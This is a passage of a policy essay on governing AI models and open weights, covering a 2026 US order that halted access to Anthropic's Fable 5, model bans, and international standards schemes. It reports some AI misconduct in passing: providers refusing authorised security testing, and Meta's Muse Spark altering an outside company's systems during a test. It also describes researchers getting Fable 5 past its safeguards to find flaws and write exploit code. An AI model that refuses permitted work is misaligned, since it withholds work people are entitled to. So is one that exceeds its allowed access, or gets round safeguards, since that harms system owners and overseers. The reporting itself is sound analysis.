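The US government went much further in June 2026, when it tried to restrict a hosted model by nationality. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

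The provider of a hosted service knows a customer's internet address, payment card and perhaps employer, but none of these establishes nationality. A French engineer in Boston may have an American address, card and employer. An American on holiday in Paris may have a French internet address, although the order did not apply to her. Many people also use a model through another company's app, so the provider sees the app's account and not the person typing.

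Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a similar problem with a model's individual answers. A company may need no licence to give certain technical information to a Canadian in Canada, but it may need one to give the same information to a South African in the United States, and it may have no lawful way to give it to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their location and identity, and the company also has to decide whether each answer contains controlled information.

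Anthropic could have asked all its users for passports, but it could not have done so on the evening the order arrived. The case is therefore strong evidence against nationality rules that take effect immediately, but weaker evidence against rules that give companies months to prepare. Large-scale identity checks are possible, since banks check millions of customers, but a foreign user could still get around them by borrowing a colleague's account.

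The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable users receive the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could argue that a rival might train a copy of the model on enough answers. The essay argues that this would probably fail, because under export law, giving someone a finished program is not a deemed export just because they could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), however, considered the government's authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

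The essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. American export law therefore applies most clearly to private weights, and it loses most of its force once the developer publishes them.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

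*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) concludes that the order was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this, since several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the new filter explains the government's reversal about as well as the availability of similar capabilities does.

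The order could not separate foreigners from Americans, but it did stop people everywhere from using the two models. If officials had found a similar problem in K3 the day after Moonshot published it, no company could have withdrawn the model. The power to withdraw a model also worries other governments. A German business lost Fable 5 because of an American decision that Germany had no part in, which gives German officials a good reason to want models they can keep on their own computers.

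### Whether a ban on a published model can work

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that governments should review open and closed models in the same way and restrict access to those that fail. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, had earlier called for mandatory safety testing of Chinese models in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. One of his examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from testing on that account. He is surely right, since publishing a model's weights does not make it safer.

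MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. Critics say reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its protections, and he replies that people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. But a company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can inspect the training data and close a customer's account. A better reply is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

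If a model fails the safety standard, the government has to keep people from getting it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because people share weights around the world within minutes and "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy answers that governments successfully ban guns even though some criminals ignore the law. He adds that people need a platform like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon to get or run a dangerous model, and that a US ban can cover both. A banned model would still be available in places such as the dark web, where ordinary users would not want to go.

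Both exaggerate somewhat. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so the largest models do not spread in minutes, though they still spread far faster than an agency can test a model and issue an order. MacCarthy overstates people's dependence on American companies, since they can also use ModelScope and foreign clouds. He recognises that facilities and users outside American jurisdiction are the main gap, and hopes that cooperation with China will close it.

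Guns are also a poor comparison, because seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, while anyone who still has a copy of a file can replace the copies that others delete. Copyright, which MacCarthy also mentions, is a closer comparison. Courts in many countries have ordered internet providers to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, but people still use it.

A ban that many people evade can still be useful. In the earlier example, the new model caused five extra harmful attacks a year in country B. If a ban kept the model from half the criminals there, that number would fall to 2.5. That reduction would be worthwhile for fraud or ordinary hacking, but much less reassuring for engineered pathogens, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and the most capable attackers are probably the best at evading a ban.

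The ban would also hurt defenders who use such models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion. That harm is easier to justify if the government bans a particular model because of its test results than if it bans every model from one country.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of published weights, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A good chokepoint would be one that most misusers must pass through and that the government can control. Requiring developers to check every customer would meet both conditions before publication, but a separate article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

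American hosting companies are a more practical target, though people who want to misuse a model can avoid them. According to an analysis in Lawfare, there was talk in the United States in the summer of 2026 of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Liability would probably end most commercial use of the models it covered quickly, because a large cloud company would not risk a penalty to keep one model. But if liability depended on where a model was developed, companies would have to drop harmless Chinese models and could keep dangerous American ones.

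### Whether restrictions move use out of sight

Gomes objects that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools. Governments would then know less about how people use AI, and might not reduce the risk much.

Much of his evidence concerns chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and DeepSeek built its R1 model despite the export controls. These cases show that determined buyers can evade controls, but not that controls have little effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also points to DeepSeek's success, but accepts that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing resources. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang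 Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Chinese companies also spend far less on AI, so the controls explain only part of that gap.

Chip smuggling cases probably understate how easily people could evade a ban on weights. A smuggler has to buy, disguise and ship every chip, whereas a person with one copy of a model can make a thousand more at almost no cost.

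Gomes's evidence on models is less direct. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers. But few governments had restricted those models, so their growth mostly shows that people wanted them. He also cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations prohibited. That is closer to his point, but some leaders only had suspicions, the survey did not measure how many employees obeyed, and breaking a workplace rule is less serious than breaking a law.

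A case involving image models supports him better. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing such models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. In July the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban clearly displaced the models, but they went to another large American company, which the same government could regulate.

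The June order might have been a better test, because it made two leading models unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks. To show that it pushed people towards open-weight models, researchers would need to compare the use of open-weight models in June with the existing trend and check whether users returned to Fable 5 in July.

Displacement matters most when the displaced users were supervised. Suppose misuse is four times as common among unsupervised users as among supervised ones. Closing a supervised service would then reduce misuse only if fewer than a quarter of its users moved to an unsupervised model. Fable 5 was a supervised service, with filters and staff looking for misuse. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines are already unsupervised, so banning the weights would remove little oversight. Gomes's argument is therefore stronger against restrictions on hosted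 models than against restrictions on open weights, his main subject.

Where a restriction would displace many people, Gomes suggests that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more of them under supervision. This could help countries with few chips of their own. But those countries would still depend on foreign providers, and a foreign government can suddenly cut off access, as happened to Fable 5's users in June.

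## The argument that the problem is social rather than technical

Safety standards for open-weight models are hard to write and harder to enforce, and some researchers think this is because models are the wrong thing to regulate. In their view, harm comes from what people do with a model, so governments should regulate those people and protect their likely victims. If they are right, it matters much less whether a standard is universal or country-specific, because neither kind of standard could show that a model is safe.

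### The argument in steps

The best-known version is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting.
2. The model does not contain those facts, and a user who means harm can leave them out of the request.
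3. A specification of the model can refer only to the model and to how it responds to requests.
4. So no specification of the model can settle whether it is safe.

The argument's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open a document. The harmful part is the document, which the model is never given. A developer could therefore reliably prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails at all.

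Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the information needed to make biological weapons is already online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, keeping cultures alive and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about bioengineering. Even a perfectly truthful model could help with disinformation. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had about 50 times the effect of false content. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

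Their claim is narrower than the title. It is mainly about misuse and allows a few exceptions, and they do not think safety training is useless.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues had already made a related argument in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which divides testing into three layers. For misinformation, a tester would first measure how often the model gets facts wrong, then whether people believe the errors, and finally whether public trust in the media suffers. The last depends partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust. Most of the tests they found covered only the model's abilities. They call such tests critical but insufficient, so they would keep them and add the other layers.

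*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, which some American judges use. A developer might guarantee that decisions based on the scores will keep racial disparities below a certain level. But a judge who follows the score for some defendants and ignores it for others can break that guarantee without anyone changing the software.

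### Refusing a request and releasing a model

The argument is stronger as an explanation of why refusals fail than as evidence that release rules must fail. A model that refuses phishing requests has to tell a criminal from a marketer, but a regulator deciding whether a developer may publish the weights does not, because both will get the weights. The regulator has to estimate what all users together will do with the model, and tests of the model can provide much of that estimate. Governments already make this kind of decision when they require prescriptions for drugs without knowing which patients would misuse them.

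Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an important advantage of closed models. The provider can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging a single request, and may be able to use a completed attack as evidence of what the customer intended. Nobody can do this with copies that people run privately. This difference in monitoring is a good reason to treat open and closed releases differently, even though Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the two may not differ much in safety.

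### What each claim implies for a universal standard

People who call AI safety a social problem may mean that harm depends on context, that acceptable risk is a political choice, or that only trusted institutions can decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. These claims have different consequences for a universal standard, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

#### Harm depends on context

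This claim does not by itself favour national rules, because contexts also vary within a country. A hospital and a gang of fraudsters in Lyon can run the same model under the same law, and a French standard for models would distinguish between them no better than a worldwide one. Selbst and colleagues warn that software designed to be fair in one court may not suit a court in another jurisdiction.

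A French hospital probably has more in common with a Japanese hospital than with a French advertising agency. The claim therefore supports separate rules for medicine, advertising and other uses, and many countries could share those rules.

Context is a reason for national rules when countries differ as a whole, for example in how well they can withstand attacks. Countries A and B in the earlier hypothetical needed different pass marks for this reason. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to AI risks, so that developers and governments can consider them alongside model tests.

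#### Acceptable risk is a political choice

No test can determine how many harmful attacks a year a government should tolerate in exchange for cheaper software and better research. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a threshold for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as a democratic institution or fair deliberation that gives the people affected a central role. They would let such decisions vary from place to place "within some range of acceptability".

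This is the best argument for country-specific pass marks, but a political choice does not have to be a national one. Governments chose together to ban biological weapons, for example. Open weights also make it harder to say whose choice it is, because many of the people a release affects live in other countries. If a legitimate process has to include them, a parliament cannot legitimately approve a dangerous release by itself, however democratic it is.

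Selbst and colleagues add that writing a contested idea into code means taking a side. This is a serious objection to training one government's view of political speech into a model's weights, but a much weaker one to leaving out instructions for nerve agents, because hardly any government openly opposes leaving them out.

#### Who may define a legitimate researcher

Downloaded weights cannot check credentials, so developers, universities or governments have to decide who qualifies for a research exception, and any of them can get it badly wrong.

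The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that commercial AI providers regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. Universities can also be too cautious. *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models* (Farahany, 2025) retells an account by Daniel Ho of Stanford, where the university required legal review of all election-related research after some political science research allegedly broke election law. The work stopped when people most needed it.

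The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests letting only verified researchers download models that are too risky to publish. It cites two precedents, the British health database UK Biobank and the American genetic database dbGaP. But since April 2025 the US government has barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from using dbGaP's restricted data, much as it bars some foreigners from working with listed pathogens.

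The claim supports letting different institutions run the research exceptions. It is barely relevant to which harms a standard should list or how testers should measure a model. It is also slightly too strong, since a law can set conditions on what people do rather than who they are, as Belgium's does for people who probe systems for flaws.

### Stronger defences instead of model rules

People who accept the social argument usually want to spend more on defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. An email filter is an example, since it works whether a person or a model wrote the message.

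Narayanan and Kapoor developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They recommend policies that they think would help however AI develops: early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. They also favour open releases and several regulators instead of one, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

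By 2026 the proposals were more specific:

- In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and for rewards to people who report flaws in their systems.
- For biology, the same essay recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps.
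- An August 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system*, proposes AI that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts at once to signs of fraud, phishing or malicious DNA designs.
- President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to repair first, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The same order set up the voluntary government review of new models, which lasts 30 days.

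These measures still leave a choice between universal and national rules. A customer turned away by a DNA supplier in one country can try a supplier in another, so screening needs a common standard at least as much as models do. Software fixes are easier to share, because a fix made in one country protects everyone who installs it. A local hospital's security is mostly a matter for its own government.

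#### Liability

Liability is the other usual remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, but wrote in 2024 that the law had no way to enforce it. A year later they warned that liability has limits, since it may be hard to prove what caused the harm and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

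Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases an open-weight model that later enables a large attack. Even a clear precedent would help little if the developer could not pay for the damage or was in a country that would not enforce the judgment. Like other national rules, liability works better against companies that sell products locally.

### Howard's case against licensing

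Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks rules on models could create a worse danger than misuse. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

Howard starts from the same premise as Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. Employees of a few companies would still have the full model, which they could fine-tune, study and use to build the next one. If AI became extremely powerful, they would pull further ahead of everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise them. Outsiders would have a strong reason to steal the weights. He thinks the board that issued the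 licences would be undemocratic and might become "the most powerful group in the world".

Howard would regulate uses of AI instead. He would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would secure chemical laboratories and similar places. He admits that making every benchtop DNA printer safe would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling every computer.

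The events of 2026 bear out some of his fears. A single American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide, and Anthropic decided when a European agency could study Mythos. The industry's open letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), makes a more patriotic version of the argument, that open weights would give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

However, Howard's case is mainly against licences to build models. A safety test before publication gives officials much less power than a licence does, particularly if the pass mark is public and weaker models are exempt, as Amodei proposed. Howard also wrote that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. In July 2023, the best open models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones. Open-weight models are now roughly three months behind the best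 closed models, which makes his advice not to rush much less convincing.

His hope that well-meaning users will protect everyone else also depends on the kind of harm. In software, one person can find a flaw and write a fix that protects millions. But a thousand vaccine researchers with the same model as a successful attacker may not be able to undo what that attacker does with a virus.

### Capabilities that are dangerous in almost any setting

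In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted sexual images of children as an exception, because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had also used intimate images made without consent as an example, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They explained in their correction that many developers refuse all requests for nude images because the drawbacks are acceptable, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

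That correction points to a better test than whether a capability is harmful in every context. Let p be the share of uses that are malicious, H the average extra harm from a malicious use, and B the average benefit of a legitimate one. Leaving the capability out of a model is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

The numbers below are invented.

| | Writing persuasive emails | Detailed help with making a virus more contagious |
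|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of uses (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average extra harm from a malicious use (H) | $500 | $100 million |
| Average benefit of a legitimate use (B) | $10 | $500 |
| Expected harm per use | $5 | $10,000 |
| Expected benefit per use | $9.90 | About $500 |

Both harms depend on context, and the model cannot detect the malicious user in either case. The decision about the virus is still clear, and it would be the same in nearly every country, because a country's defences would have to reduce the harm to a twentieth before publication made sense. The decision about emails is much closer. In a country where poor spam filters made each malicious email two and a half times as damaging, the expected harm would be $12.50 and the decision would change. A universal rule is therefore easiest to defend where the harm is so large that differences between countries do not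 affect the decision.

H includes only marginal risk, so it would be close to zero if a textbook gave the same help. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about biology, because the retrained model beat experts on written questions but not at correcting laboratory procedures. Later models may well be better at both.

### Permanent releases and slow institutions

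A society can adapt to a dangerous model only if it has time. Farahany gives a hypothetical timetable in which a developer publishes a model in January, and someone downloads it in February, modifies it in March, tests it in April and uses it to do harm in May. The authorities notice in June, but nobody can recall the model. Banks can start blocking a new kind of fraud at that point, but if the harm is a contagious virus, people have already died.

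Cars are a common example of successful adaptation. The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. This shows that societies can make a dangerous technology safer without banning it. But cars had been in wide use for around half a century by then, while defenders now have months before an ability spreads from closed AI models to open ones.

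The evidence from cybersecurity is not encouraging so far. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Mythos and similar models found flaws faster and in greater numbers, but that organisations did not repair them faster. According to an analysis in Lawfare, part of the delay arises because developers have to write and distribute each repair, and the people who run the affected systems then have to install it without interrupting their users.

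Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the US government has done little to build resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can restrict a company with one order. They admit that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They still prefer resilience because restrictions on models would gain a few months at most.

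But a few months could be very useful to a hospital with a small IT department. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before a new ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants societies to make the most of it. She presents this as an alternative to preventing the spread altogether. A developer of open weights, though, can extend the buffer only by delaying publication, so a government that relies on adaptation may still need a release rule, if only to set the length of the delay. The Centre for Future Generations asks the EU for both tiered release standards and help for businesses and critical infrastructure, because some misuse will get past any safeguard.

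### Disputes that tests can settle

Some of the disagreement about open weights is factual. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a 2024 study that judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws. In their essay that year, they asked for early warning if AI became able to carry out a complex cyberattack from start to finish. Kimi K3's one complete attack on an undefended simulated network comes close to what they described. That warning came from testing the model, so model tests are useful even to people who would put most defences elsewhere.

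On this view, it would be better for outsiders to run such tests. A developer that builds the best possible attack system may learn that its model is a good weapon and have no way to fix it, so it has a reason not to run the test. A common test run by several governments would help with this and make it harder for any one of them to dismiss an unwelcome result.

Tests could settle more of the argument about biology too. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an early OpenAI study for measuring only how well people gathered information. A better trial would give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they performed harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills. Russian and American scientists could accept the result even if they disagreed completely about politics.

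A test result will not settle how much risk is acceptable, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that choosing what to measure is already a value judgement. For example, the American evaluation of DeepSeek tested for Chinese talking points but not American ones. This is a reason for countries to choose the tests together, but not to doubt a careful measurement of whether a model can break into a network.

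### Which premises hold for which harms

Harm depends on context for nearly everything a model can do, but rules on models can still help in many of those cases.

| Harm | Does the social argument hold? | Where rules would do most good |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraud | Yes, because the same text can be honest or criminal | Email filters, banks and police |
| Disinformation and political speech | Yes, and governments also disagree about what is harmful | National law and online platforms |
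| Bad medical advice and unfair hiring | Mostly, because the harm depends on the product and how people use it | Rules for each use, and liability |
| Cyberattacks | Partly, because attackers and defenders need the same skills | Tests before release, time for defenders and faster repairs |
| Biological and chemical weapons | For general science, but not for the most specific help | Limits on the model, and DNA screening everywhere |
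| Sexual images of children | No, except that authorised testers need protection | Limits on the model, and criminal law |

Cyberattacks are the hardest case because a model that is good at finding software flaws may do a great deal of harm until people have repaired the worst of them, and more good than harm afterward. Whether to publish it therefore depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and software companies can make repairs. That speed differs from country to country, and no test of the model can measure it.

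## Designs that combine a common core with national rules

Governments already share safety rules for aircraft, electrical goods and traded products without making their national laws identical. These arrangements depend partly on countries' ability to stop physical objects at the border, so only parts of them would work for open weights.

### Civil aviation: states declare their differences

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. ICAO adopts common standards on matters such as airworthiness and pilots' licences. ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that a standard takes effect unless a majority of states disapprove. Each state must then follow it or tell ICAO how its practice differs.

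States have 60 days from an amendment's adoption to give this notice, according to the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2026), and ICAO must pass it on to all other members. ICAO warns that crews may meet national procedures that differ from its own, and it holds airlines and other operators responsible for knowing them.

A state that files a difference can lose other states' recognition of its airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences, because Article 33 of the Convention requires recognition only if the state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum. Each state also has sovereignty over its own airspace, so it can keep out aircraft it considers unsafe. In 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until Mexico regained its safety rating in 2023.

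A public register of national differences would be cheap and useful for AI, because a company that builds a product on Kimi K3 could look up what each market requires. But countries cannot block a model file the way they can refuse a plane permission to land. A downloaded model also behaves the same way in every country, whereas a pilot can change procedures on entering another country's airspace.

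The Chicago Convention does not cover military, customs and police aircraft. An AI agreement might need a similar exemption, since many governments want to keep their own cyber capabilities.

### Electrical safety: one test report with national additions

The CB scheme lets makers of electrical goods use one set of test results in many countries. IECEE, the international body that runs the scheme, describes the ideal as "one product, one test, one mark" in *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*.

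Suppose a Korean company wants to sell a kettle in Canada and Australia. A Korean laboratory tests it against the international standard and any extra requirements that Canada and Australia have declared. A Korean certification body issues a certificate, which the company takes to certification bodies in those countries. They can grant their national safety marks without repeating the whole test. NEMA, the American association of electrical manufacturers, notes that members of this scheme may keep national differences if they declare them clearly to the other members.

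The scheme works because certification bodies trust tests they did not run. IECEE (2019) attributes this trust to peer assessment, in which members check the competence of each other's laboratories and certifiers. American and Chinese certification bodies both take part, so political rivalry does not rule out accepting a rival's test report.

A model file suits this system better than a kettle does in one respect. A CB certificate covers samples of a product, and the factory might later change a part, whereas a file's hash can show that a downloaded copy is identical to the one the laboratory tested. But the test results may not hold for a modified copy, and people fine-tune models more often than they rewire kettles, so the test report would have to include results after hostile fine-tuning.

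Commercial secrecy is also less of an obstacle than it is for closed models, because a developer that plans to publish its weights next month loses little by showing them to a foreign laboratory now. The developer does need to leave enough time for testing. The CB scheme's rules require certification bodies to arrange testing within a month of an application, whereas the British and American testers had eleven days with K3 before Moonshot released the weights.

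### Trade law: departures need a reason

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A member can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Its regulations must not restrict trade more than necessary. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

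A separate WTO agreement on food safety lets members set stricter rules if they have a scientific justification. The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones tested this provision. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, and the United States later imposed retaliatory tariffs. The EU was able to keep the ban anyway because its officials could keep the beef out, and it eventually negotiated a settlement.

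The duty to give reasons would be valuable for AI because a government that rejected a foreign test result would have to explain what the test had missed. This would make it harder to disguise protection for a domestic company as a safety measure. But these rules mainly restrain importing countries that are too strict. With open weights, the greater danger is a country that lets its developers publish too much, and trade law does not oblige that country to tighten its rules. It is also unclear whether a free download counts as a traded product.

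Trade law also needs international standards to refer to. The three main standards bodies, ISO, IEC and ITU, issued a joint statement on AI in December 2025. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), they promised to take more account of social questions and human rights. These commitments cover how the bodies write standards and do not include a limit on what a published model may do.

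### Four proposals for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a new organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only in proportion to demonstrated safety, and Gomes proposes an agency loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for national legislation and invited other governments to adapt it.

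| Proposal | Who sets the core | Who tests | What happens to a country that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues: certified jurisdictions | A new International AI Organization, working with national regulators | Developers or third parties, under national regulators whom the organisation checks | Members stop importing goods that rely on its AI and may stop exporting chips to it |
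| Özcan and colleagues: tiered release | National AI safety institutes at first, ideally a formal standards body later | Developers and the institutes | Nothing specified |
| Gomes: an agency like the IAEA | Governments, through multilateral negotiation | Evaluators before release; chips and regional authorities verify compliance | Members could use export controls and deny it access to certified computing |
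| Anthropic: a national framework | Each government for itself | Developers and independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Nothing specified |

#### Certifying countries instead of companies

Certifying a country means checking both its laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. Trager and colleagues base this approach partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering against 11 outcomes and lists the countries whose controls are weak. National regulators would deal directly with companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets.

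The plan's most original part is its enforcement. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement is costly, so each member tends to wait for the others to act. Under a stronger version of the plan, a country could be certified only if its own law already banned the relevant trade with uncertified countries. Sanctions would then start automatically, and governments would have to act to prevent them. The weakness is that if one very large market left, the others might relax their rules too.

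Certification suits open weights in one important way, because it focuses on the government that could have stopped a release. Trade sanctions fit less well because a company that gives its model away has few sales to lose, though its government might worry about the country's other exporters. Inspectors would also have to determine which model a product relied on, and AI now writes so much software that a strict import ban could cover almost any product containing a chip.

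Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing rule for models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Kimi K2 used about three times that, by the rough estimate given earlier. They would also have regulators require measures against forbidden fine-tuning and unauthorised copying, but an open-weight developer could not guarantee that such measures would work. A country that adopted the sketch as written might therefore have to forbid most open releases of capable models, although the general design would also work with a higher threshold and a separate rule for published weights.

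#### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but still had clear scientific value, its developer could give verified researchers access or let people use it in a controlled environment without releasing the weights. The developer would withhold the model if there were no safe way to release it.

The paper illustrates the need for common tiers with two models from May 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons and gave it extra protections. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. That index does not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, but without a common test, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was.

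The proposal relies on AI safety institutes to set the thresholds because Özcan and colleagues think that formal international standards take too long. They suggest that the institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, which could use classified information to design a test and then publish guidance without the sensitive details. This would probably improve the tests, but it could make foreign governments less willing to trust them, since those governments would have to accept a threshold without seeing its basis.

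Tiered release defines what a responsible country should do, but it gives other countries little reason to adopt it. It therefore works better as the content of an agreement than as a way to enforce one.

#### The comparison with nuclear inspections

IAEA inspectors can keep accounts of nuclear material because uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and impossible to copy. Model weights have neither property, and Gomes compares them to encryption software, which the US government failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s. He would therefore have the agency monitor advanced chips instead.

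The agency would routinely check records of how much computing a developer had used and whether it had completed its safety tests. Unexplained computing use, missing reports or credible complaints would lead to closer scrutiny. Penalties for breaking the rules would escalate from required corrections to loss of certification and, in serious cases, referral to a multilateral body. Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, would do much of the checking so that richer countries did not control the whole process.

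These steps could influence a developer's next training run, but withdrawing a certificate would not take a published model out of circulation. The IAEA also depends on governments to act on what it finds. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite years of inspections and negotiations.

The nuclear treaty also promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Open weights undermine this kind of bargain because a government cannot make access conditional on good behaviour when anyone can download the model. Cheung and Wang point out that developing countries already have the benefit of China's models. A government could still offer computing power, training or early access to unpublished models.

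#### Anthropic's framework

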